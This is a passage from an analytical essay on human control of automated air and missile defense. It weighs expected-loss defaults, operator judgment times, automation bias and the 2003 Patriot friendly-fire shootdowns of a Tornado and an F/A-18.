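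Longer chains of command widen the gap between requiring consent and allowing a veto. Suppose two people supervise each shot and each has an 80 percent chance of responding correctly in time. If both must approve, a shot at a real missile goes ahead 64 percent of the time. If either can veto, a wrong shot gets through 4 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the two people fail independently. Two people looking at the same mistaken track are likely to make the same mistake, so the second veto probably stops fewer wrong shots than this.

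### When firing should be the default

American policy does not settle which default to use. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement. The people who configure a system therefore have to weigh the harm each kind of error would cause.

Let π be the chance that the track is a real attack, L the loss if a real attack is not engaged, and F the loss if the system shoots a friend or a civilian. If nobody can judge the track in time, firing by default is better only when

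πL > (1 − π)F

This is the same comparison as the earlier threshold for a crew that has to choose, with π replacing *p* and L replacing *M*. Here it determines what the system should do if the crew does not choose.

The losses in these two invented cases are in arbitrary units. In the first, the track looks like a ballistic missile, so π is 0.98. L is 20, and F is 2 because few friendly objects look like this. The expected loss is 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 from holding fire and 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 from firing, so the system should fire. In the second, the track looks like an aircraft and might be an airliner. L is still 20, but π is 0.6 and F is 200. The expected loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12 from holding fire and 0.4 × 200 = 80 from firing, so the system should hold fire even though the track is more likely than not to be an attacker.

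The choice matters most when time is shortest. Let *q* be the chance that the operator judges the track correctly in time. The default then decides only the remaining cases, so choosing the wrong one costs an extra

(1 − *q*) × |πL − (1 − π)F|

For the ballistic track, the two defaults differ by 19.56. The wrong default is worse by about 2 if the operator has plenty of time and *q* is 0.9, and by 17.6 if the operator has only a few seconds and *q* falls to 0.1.

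Bode and Watts argue that human approval can turn into a de facto "time-restricted veto" when a system operates at machine speed. They are right that the operator may have equally little chance to think under either arrangement, but if the operator does nothing, a system that needs approval holds fire and a system subject to a veto fires. These different defaults give 19.6 and 0.04 in the first invented case, and 12 and 80 in the second.

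An all-or-none mode also raises the expected loss. Suppose that one ballistic track and one aircraft track appear and nobody can judge either. The expected loss is 80.04 if the battery fires at both, 31.6 if it holds fire on both, and 12.04 if it fires only at the ballistic track. A single switch for the whole battery can't produce this last combination unless other settings separate the two tracks.

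The best default depends on the response as well as the target. If a ship automatically launches decoys in response to a doubtful track, a mistake would not harm anyone aboard an airliner, so F is close to zero. It can therefore make sense to launch decoys by default but require the operator's consent for missiles.

The rule so far leaves out the chance that an interceptor misses. If interceptors are equally likely to hit missiles and aircraft, the chance of a hit cancels from both sides of the inequality. But an airliner is easier to hit than a ballistic missile, so firing does more expected harm relative to what it saves, and the case for holding fire is stronger. The price of the interceptor and the risk of having none left later also favor holding fire.

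### If the track is in the wrong class

The defaults in both examples remain the better choices even if the estimate of π is far off. With the same losses, firing at the ballistic track is better unless π falls to 9 percent, and holding fire on the aircraft-like track is better unless π reaches 91 percent. Choosing correctly therefore doesn't require a precise estimate, which is a strong argument for setting the default in advance, although whether doing so amounts to human control is disputed.

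A classification error is much more dangerous because it changes both π and F. If the software labels the aircraft-like track a ballistic missile, it will apply the rule for missiles and fire, as if the losses were 19.6 from holding and 0.04 from shooting. The correct losses are 12 from holding and 80 from shooting.

Even rare errors of this kind can reverse the right default. Suppose the software mislabels one friendly airliner in a thousand as a ballistic missile, and a battery tracks a thousand airliners for every ten genuine ballistic tracks of the kind in the first example. Eleven tracks will then have the missile label. Holding fire on all of them gives an average loss of 10 × 19.6 = 196. Firing at all of them gives an average loss of 10 × 0.04 for the ten correct labels plus 200 for the airliner, or 200.4. Holding fire is now slightly better, even though the software labels 99.9 percent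 of the airliners correctly.

With only five genuine ballistic tracks among the same thousand airliners, the expected loss is 98 from holding fire and 200.2 from firing. With fifty, it is 980 from holding and 202 from firing. Automatic fire can therefore be justified during a heavy raid but reckless on a quiet day, even with the same software and error rate. If a crew leaves the system in automatic mode after the raid ends, that default may no longer be right.

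Later versions of Patriot seem to have fired by default at one class of target, ballistic missiles. Hawley mentions batteries in a "tactical ballistic missile automatic" mode in 2003. The inequality makes it reasonable to reserve automatic fire for ballistic missiles, but this does not protect an aircraft that the software misclassifies as one.

A classification error can also reduce the time available to correct it. If the software classifies a high-flying aircraft as a ballistic missile, the operator may see a countdown of seconds instead of minutes and believe that the interceptor launch cannot wait.

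## What can a person judge in a few seconds?

To stop a launch at an aircraft that the software has labeled a ballistic missile, the operator has to notice the countdown, work out that the label is wrong, and put a hold on the target. All of this has to fit into the decision window, so noticing and acting reduce the time for judgment:

time to judge = decision window − time to notice − time to act

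Simulator studies of automated cars give a rough idea of how long noticing and acting take. In these studies, the car drives itself until a warning tells the driver to take over. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites one in which drivers looked up from another task after 0.5 seconds on average and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. Suppose that an operator at a console also needs half a second to look and, after deciding, one second to reach the control. If the operator has 11 seconds against a fast sea-skimming missile, that leaves 9.5 seconds for judgment. If six such missiles appear together, the operator has less than 2 seconds for each. An operator who has to look and reach again each time would have about a third of a second to judge each missile.

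Averages can also hide how much people differ. In experiments by Eriksson and Stanton, described in Claims Journal (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Designers should allow for this whole range instead of the mean or median, because a window as long as the median response would be too short for half of all responses. Operators under attack would presumably hurry more than these drivers did, but some would still be much slower than others.

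### Ten seconds to check a recommendation

Judgment is harder to time because it depends on what the person has to look at. One of the closest experiments to the console task comes from *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012), which reused a simulated military task from a 2007 study of imperfect automation by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman. One hundred adults aged 18 to 28 looked at a map of enemy and friendly units and had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the friendly artillery unit that should engage it, following fixed rules about distance.

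A computer aid recommended a pair of units, and participants could click a button to see the distances behind the recommendation. They first did 50 trials without the aid, then 50 in which it was always right, then 200 in which it was right 80 percent of the time. The experimenters told them only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

The study was mainly about genetics. It compared two groups of 50 people with different variants of a gene that affects the brain's balance of dopamine and norepinephrine. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in each group.

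| Condition | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Aid that was always right | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| 80 percent reliable aid, when it was right | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| 80 percent reliable aid, when it was wrong | 86.5 | 75.4 |

The second group's drop from 90.6 to 75.4 percent is typical of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it. The first group's drop was much smaller. The experimenters call for a replication in a larger sample, so the genetic result is not yet a basis for choosing crews.

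Even so, the people in the more biased group were a useful check. The aid alone would have got 20 of 100 recommendations wrong. These participants corrected about 15 of those but went wrong on 7 or 8 of the 80 that were right, which left 12 errors instead of 20. They also did better than they had without the aid.

Whether this holds for a better machine depends on how often people spoil its correct answers. Let *r* be the machine's reliability, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *e* the share of its correct answers that the person gets wrong. The check reduces the number of errors only if

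(1 − *r*) × *c* > *r* × *e*

or, equivalently, if *r* is less than *c* / (*c* + *e*). With the more biased group's figures, *c* is 0.754 and *e* is 0.094, so the check helps only if the machine is less than 89 percent reliable. For the other group, the limit is 90 percent. If the machine were 99 percent reliable and people behaved in the same way, they would turn 1 error in 100 into between 9 and 10.

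People would probably interfere less with a better machine, but they do not stop altogether. Even with the aid that was always right, both groups got about 6 percent of their decisions wrong. Wrong shots and missed attackers also do different amounts of harm. At 99 percent reliability and the rates above, a veto would be worth having only if a wrong shot did at least 12 times as much harm as a missed attacker. Shooting down a misidentified airliner could do that much harm, but shooting down a friendly drone would not.

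The experiment used a consent arrangement, since nothing counted as a decision until the participant made a choice. A trial that ran past ten seconds was a failure even if the aid was right. Under a veto, the aid's recommendation would have gone through on those trials. This would have lowered *e*, because slow participants would have spoiled fewer correct recommendations. *c* would have stayed the same, because a trial with wrong advice fails whether time runs out or the advice goes through.

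Practice seems to have mattered too. The low-activity group did better with wrong advice than with none, probably because they had done the trials without the aid first. Comparing the first and last rows of the table therefore probably understates the harm from wrong advice. Comparing the last two rows avoids this problem because those trials came from the same blocks.

Professionals have similar trouble. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found that reliable automation helped controllers detect conflicts between aircraft better and sooner than they did by hand. Their performance on this main task dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. It was slightly worse when the automation tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms, though the difference was only marginally significant.

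*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) is a more distant comparison, because its participants sorted shapes into categories. Correct cues from a machine helped them on difficult items but generally did not make their decision-making more efficient. People may therefore most welcome an aid in the cases they would find hardest to check.

### Three seconds or five?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims that people cannot build even minimal situation awareness in less than about three seconds. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The group also claims that understanding improves until about seven seconds and then levels off, and it proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for many lethal decisions. Its sources for these thresholds are the driver study by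 Lu and colleagues and a 2011 Canadian report on combat identification.

Lu and colleagues showed 34 licensed drivers 24 animated clips of a three-lane highway with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a map and indicated whether each one was faster or slower than their own.

How long participants needed depended on what they were asked. They remembered which lane the cars were in better after 3 seconds than after 1, but did not improve significantly after that. The number of cars they placed stopped improving after 7 seconds, and their accuracy about distance stopped improving after 12. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The eye-tracking data suggest this is because participants first looked around to find the cars and only then followed individual ones.

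The three-second minimum seems to come from a pilot study in which seven people watched similar scenes and pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and nobody felt ready in less than three. This does not establish that judgment fails below three seconds, because the group was very small and feeling ready is a weak guide to performance. In the main experiment, participants who thought they had too little time did not necessarily do worse.

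In other studies, drivers needed more time for harder tasks. Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, warned drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. The drivers needed at least 8 seconds of warning to detect it as accurately as when they had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that visually distracted drivers take about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness.

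*Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a notice from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, reports another simulator study, in which drivers played a game on a tablet until the warning came. They looked at 29 percent of the hidden hazards when they had four seconds to take over, and 47 percent when they had six.

The next table lists these times in order. All except the figure for distracted drivers appear in Lu and colleagues' article, either as their own results or results they cite.

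| What the driver had to do | Time |
|---|---|
| Look up from another task | 0.5 s on average |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 s on average |
| Check the mirrors | About 3 s on average |
| Remember which lane each car was in | No clear gain after 3 s |
| Remember how many cars there were | No clear gain after 7 s |
| Regain situation awareness after visual distraction | About 7 s |
| Detect a hidden hazard as well as an active driver | At least 8 s |
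| Remember how far away the cars were | No clear gain after 12 s |
| Judge their relative speeds | Still improving at 20 s |
| Fully stabilize control of the car | Up to 20 or 40 s |

Five seconds is enough for the simpler tasks in this table but too short for the others. It is a defensible compromise for a legal minimum, but no experiment here showed that judgment first becomes possible at five seconds.

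The Canadian report supports the upper end of the argument even less well. According to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the report found that delays of roughly ten seconds in updating positions made combat identification significantly less effective. ARI treats this as an upper limit, beyond which waiting does real harm. But these delays made the information older without giving anyone longer to think. An aircraft at 250 m/s flies 2.5 km in ten seconds, so an old position could easily mislead an operator. The finding is a reason to give operators fresh data, but it doesn't show whether more time to look at that data would help them.

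The group acknowledges that it uses drivers as a stand-in because direct research is limited. It would also exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions.

### What carries over to a radar console

The steps probably come in the same order in missile defense. An operator who has been doing something else also has to look up, find the relevant track and see what is around it before judging it. A crowded screen should take longer to understand than an empty one. Experience should help too, since people who drove more often made smaller errors in judging distance and speed in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

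The times themselves apply less well to operators, partly because a driver has to infer another car's speed from how the scene changes, whereas an operator can read a track's speed and height as numbers. A few seconds may therefore be enough to notice a label that is badly wrong. For example, by the same simple physics as the earlier flight-time formula, a ballistic missile fired from 300 km away arrives at about 1,700 m/s, and any display that gives speed would show the difference between that and an aircraft flying level at 250 m/s.

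Changes in a track's behavior take longer to establish. Suppose an aircraft climbs at 10 m/s and each altitude reading can be wrong by 50 m in either direction. Two readings five seconds apart should differ by 50 m, but measurement error alone could produce a difference of up to 100 m. After 20 seconds the true difference is 200 m, so the operator can be sure the aircraft is climbing. The operator needs the extra 15 seconds because the evidence does not exist earlier.

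The two alarms also mean different things. A take-over warning in a car means that the automation has reached its limits and the driver needs to step in. The countdown in Patriot's automatic mode appears whether or not the software has classified the track correctly, so the operator still has to find out whether anything is wrong. Drivers can also look at the road itself, and slowing down is often a safe response when they are unsure, whereas an operator who holds fire when unsure may let a missile through.

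Experts can recognize some things very quickly. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists who saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second detected 70 percent of the obvious cancers and 30 percent of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 percent, so the extra time helped more with the subtle cancers. These figures don't include how often the radiologists saw cancer where there was none, which would matter just as much for a crew deciding whether to stop a shot.

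Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that training can speed up practiced, intuitive reactions, at least to a point, but not conscious deliberation. She acknowledges that the division between these two kinds of thinking is controversial. If she is broadly right, training can teach a crew to compare the label with the speed and height almost by reflex, but it would not help them in the same way with an unfamiliar situation where the clues conflict.

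### Something to check the label against

Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment could find the right answer themselves, because the map showed the positions of all the units and the button displayed the distances. The group that resisted wrong advice clicked the button more than twice as often as the other group when the advice was wrong, but about as often when it was right. Something on the map had presumably made them suspicious before they clicked.

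An operator who sees only the software's label cannot become suspicious in this way. The odds form of Bayes' rule explains why more time does not help:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if the track is hostile / chance of the clue if it is friendly)

Suppose a track labeled hostile is hostile 95 percent of the time, so the odds that it is hostile are 19 to 1. An operator who looks at the label again, or at a second screen that copies it, is equally likely to see "hostile" whether the label is right or wrong. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 however long the operator looks.

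Now suppose that the operator calls a headquarters that knows the flight plans. Headquarters recognizes 80 percent of friendly aircraft and mistakes only 1 percent of attackers for friendly aircraft. If it reports that the aircraft is friendly, the odds that the track is hostile become 19 × 0.01 / 0.80, or about 0.24 to 1, and the chance falls from 95 to 19 percent. If it doesn't recognize the aircraft, the chance rises to about 99 percent.

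Calling headquarters is useful only if headquarters has its own information. If the officer there reads the label from a shared display, the answer adds no information, although the operator may mistake it for a second opinion. A 15-second call would fit into the minute available against a slower sea-skimming missile but not into the 11 seconds available against a faster one.

A track's speed and height are partly independent of its label. The radar measures speed and height, and the software infers the label from them and from other data. If the measurements are right, an operator can use them to catch a wrong label. If the radar has produced a track where there is nothing, the speed and height are false as well. Hawley reports that the U.S. Army has changed its training since 2003 to teach Patriot crews to query the system to confirm or reject its classification and identification of a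 track. This should help most when the measurements are right but the label is wrong.

To use such a query well, operators need to know how the software arrives at its label. Patriot crews seem aware of this. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and had them rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8. Difficulty understanding and combining critical information came second, with 5.6. When the interviewers asked which single skill would help most, the soldiers gave 31 answers, of which eight concerned knowledge of the system and only four concerned thinking faster.

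The soldiers ranked automation bias second to last, with a score of 3.0. The bias could be rare in Patriot crews, or people who have it may not notice it. Warrant officers who specialize in the system were more worried about it than the others, which fits the second explanation, but the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) provide some indirect support in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task and measured how much they knew about AI. They expected people who knew the least to distrust the machine, those who knew a little to trust it too much, and those who knew more to be less prone to either error. The results strongly supported this. If the same is true of missile crews, a short course on an automated system could make new operators trust it more without making them better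 at checking it. However, a survey of the general public is weak evidence about soldiers who use the same system every day.

### One minute after a day of boredom

Participants in laboratory studies expect something to happen, but a missile-defense crew may wait for months. In 2004, after Patriot crews had shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, Major General Michael Vane sent an email from Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defense school. According to Hawley, Vane asked how to establish vigilance at the right time and described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

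Hawley says people are very poor at staying vigilant for long periods and at maintaining the broad awareness they would need to intervene well. He thinks it is often unreasonable to expect them to reliably supervise a complex automated system. This is one specialist's opinion, though he had warned the Army about such problems in 1992.

The ten-second experiment supports him on one point. In the block where the aid was always right, participants hardly ever clicked the button to check it, even though the experimenters had told them it could be wrong. They may still have checked some recommendations against the map, which would leave no record. The block had 50 trials of at most ten seconds each, so it lasted no more than about eight minutes, whereas a Patriot operator may see correct labels for weeks.

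The experiment also made errors much more common than they would be on a real watch. In the 80 percent condition, the aid gave wrong advice 40 times in about half an hour, which gave participants a good reason to keep checking it. They therefore probably caught a larger share of errors than a crew would if its first wrong label came after a long quiet period.

Devitt suggests reducing the boredom with an automated system that condenses the uneventful hours and draws a person's attention only to changes or ambiguities. Her example is a robotic surveillance boat that sails by itself and switches to remote control when it needs a human, for instance to avoid a collision. A missile crew with such a system would notice the alarm more easily but might find the track harder to judge. An operator who has not been following the airspace would have to begin with the simplest steps in the driver table,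 such as finding out how many other tracks there are, with the countdown already running.

Early warning helps more, when crews get it. The Patriot crews at Al Udeid had a day's notice of the Iranian attack, and some ships in the Red Sea detected a surveillance drone minutes before the missiles. These crews were alert when the first track appeared. But these warnings come from the enemy's preparations, so they can't prepare a crew for software that mislabels a friendly aircraft on a quiet day, when automatic fire is hardest to justify.

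## What did the human check do in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003?

Twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot software misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile, and nobody stopped the shot. On the night of 22 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by American Patriots in that war. The other nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles.

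### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Tornado had just begun its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was heading straight for the battery. An IFF query brought no reply, and the crew fired in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

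The software identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The record of the war supports this view. The system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the Tornado was the only target that an American battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile.

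The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it may have seemed to the crew. The software's criteria already included it, so an operator who treated it as further confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. A Mode 1 query would have helped only if the fault had left that mode working. American investigators attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), while the British board listed eight contributory factors.

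It was predictable that some friendly aircraft would not reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If Mode 4 failed on just 1 percent of those sorties, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply. Adding the nine missiles makes 419 tracks without a reply, about 2 percent of them hostile. Identifying a hostile track therefore also depends on its flight profile, and the profile criteria were too broad in the Tornado's case.

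### One minute or ten seconds

ARI cites the Tornado shootdown to support its proposed five-second minimum. It claims, without a source, that less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact, and that this was too short for a trained operator to override the recommendation. Hawley gave a similar figure in 2007, a decision time of under ten seconds, also without a source and in a sentence about ballistic missiles.

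The British board's figure of about one minute is much better supported. The board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, statements from British and American witnesses, and information from the parallel U.S. Army investigations. ARI's version is also hard to reconcile with the aircraft's height, which was 17,938 feet, or nearly 5.5 km. An interceptor flying at 900 m/s, as in the earlier examples, needs about six seconds to climb that far, even straight up. That would leave less than four seconds for detection, classification, the IFF query and the launch.

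Hawley's figure could still be right if it measures how long the crew took to decide, and the board's minute measures how long it had. Neither account confirms this, but it would fit the crew's training to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

The board believed waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute is also long enough for the 15-second call to headquarters discussed earlier. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, but the crew could reach its battalion by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would likely have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly.

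ARI concedes that a five-second minimum might not have prevented the shootdown. The crew had a minute, so a five-second minimum would have made no difference, and the case is a poor example of a crew running out of time.

The crew still has a good reason to engage early, because doing so may leave time for shoot-look-shoot, in which it launches one interceptor, checks the result and launches another if needed. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, the second attempt raises the overall chance to 96 percent. Suppose that waiting gives up this second attempt but always reveals a friendly aircraft, and that a real missile would kill the three soldiers in the shelter. Waiting then loses 0.16 × 3 = 0.48 lives on average if the track is a real missile, and saves 0.96 × 2 = 1.92 on average if it is a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. By this count, the crew should wait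 unless it is more than 80 percent sure that the track is a real missile. The threshold would be lower if the calculation included the troops the battery protects, who would be exposed to the next attack if the battery lost its radar.

It is unclear whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved the shot, as in semi-automatic mode, or failed to stop it, as in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but does not name the mode. Slides from an MIT course (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004) list the shootdowns as "believed" to have happened in automatic mode but give no evidence. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns but does not describe the Tornado engagement step by step. In either mode, the crew would have relied on the same symbol and the same missing reply.

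### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders introduced the "second look" described earlier, which kept the launchers on standby. It failed within eleven days.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back toward the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) uses unnamed sources to describe what happened at Echo Battery. The radar display there showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery. The battalion's control post had the same track, and an officer there ordered the battery to bring up its launchers.

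According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion meant this only as preparation. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that White radioed that he saw two launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director.

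The published accounts disagree about what the control post ordered. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing a U.S. Central Command summary, reports that the control post ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News quotes a passage from the summary in which the control post orders the battery "to launch status" and two interceptors then launch. The quoted wording fits Hawley's account better. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but its summary does not explain how.

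The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says there was nothing at that position. On his account, the PAC-3 interceptor turned on its seeker as it approached the supposed missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Central Command concluded that two batteries and the control post had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol combines elements of both explanations and suggests that two similar radars tracking one aircraft in the same mode can generate a "ghost" that looks like a ballistic missile. These explanations are hard to test because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

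The operators seem to have treated one error as several independent reports. One battery reported a missile, the control post accepted it, and seconds later a second battery detected it too. Central Command found that this made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Suppose the chance of a real missile was 50 percent after the first report, and that a second battery would certainly detect a real one. If false tracks arose independently and the second battery had a 10 percent chance of seeing one, its report would raise the chance of a real missile to 91 percent. If both radars were subject to the same interference and the second battery had an 80 percent chance of seeing a false track, its report would raise the chance only to 56 percent.

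### Time, trust and a misleading order

Lack of time explains more of this shootdown than of the first. A console control could show whether a track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs reports that the interceptors launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, the system relabeled White's wingman as a ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screen. Alpha also had orders to launch, but it was farther back, so its officers had more time. They waited to examine the flight data, and the second F/A-18 survived.

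The comparison is imperfect because Echo appeared to be the missile's target, while Alpha was well to the rear. Also, if Alpha's launchers were still on standby, its officers could hold fire by not carrying out the order. Once Echo's crew had obeyed the order, the software fired without requiring another decision.

Training to trust the system fits the Tornado case better. Hawley quotes official investigators who criticized "rote drills", and an Army board that called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Prewar tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the Army did not include this in operator training. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, who did what the Army had taught them.

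The soldiers near Karbala had more reason to be suspicious, because they had seen false missile tracks for weeks. Riggs, who was traveling with their battalion before the invasion, saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center and shout "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down an F/A-18. But they had not seen a false track quite like the one on 2 April, which his sources describe as highly credible. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its battalion. The crew had the authority to shoot but held fire because it did not trust the system. There had been no time for new training, so the shootdown had probably made the crew more cautious.

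According to an internal Army report cited by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had experienced false tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father told Riggs that pilots weren't warned either.

The standby arrangement was a serious design fault, because the officer who gave the final order apparently did not know that it would fire the missiles. A separate command to fire would have restored the second look. But it might not have saved White, since the operators were by then confident they faced a real missile and believed they had to act quickly. The director might have ordered the launch a few seconds later. The Tornado shootdown does not seem to involve this mistake, as there is no sign that the Patriot crew misunderstood the controls.

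### Hawley's conditions

Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This fits the Tornado case, where the crew accepted the software's classification, so the result was the same as if the software had fired by itself.

It fits the second case less well. Riggs reports that there were hundreds of false missile tracks and that batteries fired at very few of them. Many probably appeared before the war or threatened nothing, so the crews shouldn't be credited with stopping hundreds of bad shots. But Alpha's officers on 2 April and Echo's crew the next day did refuse to follow the software, even though their formal training was presumably much like other crews'.

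Hawley sets three conditions for the prudent use of such systems. Users must accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it and when to check it more closely. Crews need expertise from long hands-on practice with difficult cases. Developers must be able to revise the design based on tests with operators. He compares the usual Pentagon process to a waterfall, because most serious evaluation comes near the end, when little time or money is left to revise the design.

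A more skeptical and better trained crew might have used the minute it had to check the Tornado. Earlier trials with real operators might have shown how broad the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were, and could have given commanders a better safeguard than the one they improvised during the war. The Tornado's IFF would still have failed, so Hawley's conditions seem suited to catching such errors rather than preventing all of them. He is also cautious about how much training can achieve, and says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system.

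### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic launcher modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connected battalions to higher headquarters, and software that better classified and identified aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the board's findings recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after each takeoff.

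The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's actions. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but thought such a system was poorly suited to a war with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile engaged. The U.S. Army then tested a Fire Coordination Center, modeled on the combat information centers of Aegis ships, which could take over firing decisions from the two operators in the van. Hawley, whose team took part in the test, reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Ten years later, he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

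Of the changes, the transfer of firing authority to the Air Force affected the crews most. The case for tighter rules was strong. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that if Patriot crews could not tell a missile from an airplane, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". Moving the decision to an Air Force controller can also add information, because the controller may know where friendly aircraft are supposed to be.

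Consulting a controller takes time. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a flight time of three to four minutes for the Al Samoud, one of Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles. Suppose the flight takes three minutes, the battery has a firm track after 60 seconds, and the interceptor must launch 40 seconds before impact. That leaves 80 seconds. If a message takes 20 seconds in each direction, the controller has 40 seconds to decide. This might work with a single missile and a good radio link, but it would be much harder with several missiles at once, and impossible if the link failed. Hawley thinks that ballistic missile engagements are often too fast for this arrangement to be practical, and that it effectively "took Patriot out of the fight".

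The restriction did no harm in that war because there were no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage. False tracks were still appearing, so holding fire by default made sense by the same calculation as before. Had the restriction been in place on 20 March, a late permission to fire could have led to many more deaths than the two shootdowns did. According to Riggs, the Army credited the first intercept that day with protecting 4,000 soldiers. The risk would be similar against any enemy with many missiles left to fire.

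## Did commanders with more time decide better?

When the Air Force took over firing authority in Iraq, it gave the decision to people who had more information but had to wait for messages. If the human check fails mainly for lack of time, crews with minutes should decide better than crews with seconds. Four cases allow a rough test of this. In each, no weapon would fire unless a person ordered it, and official investigators later reconstructed the decision.

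### USS Stark: no shot at a real attacker

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew fired no weapons and launched no decoys.

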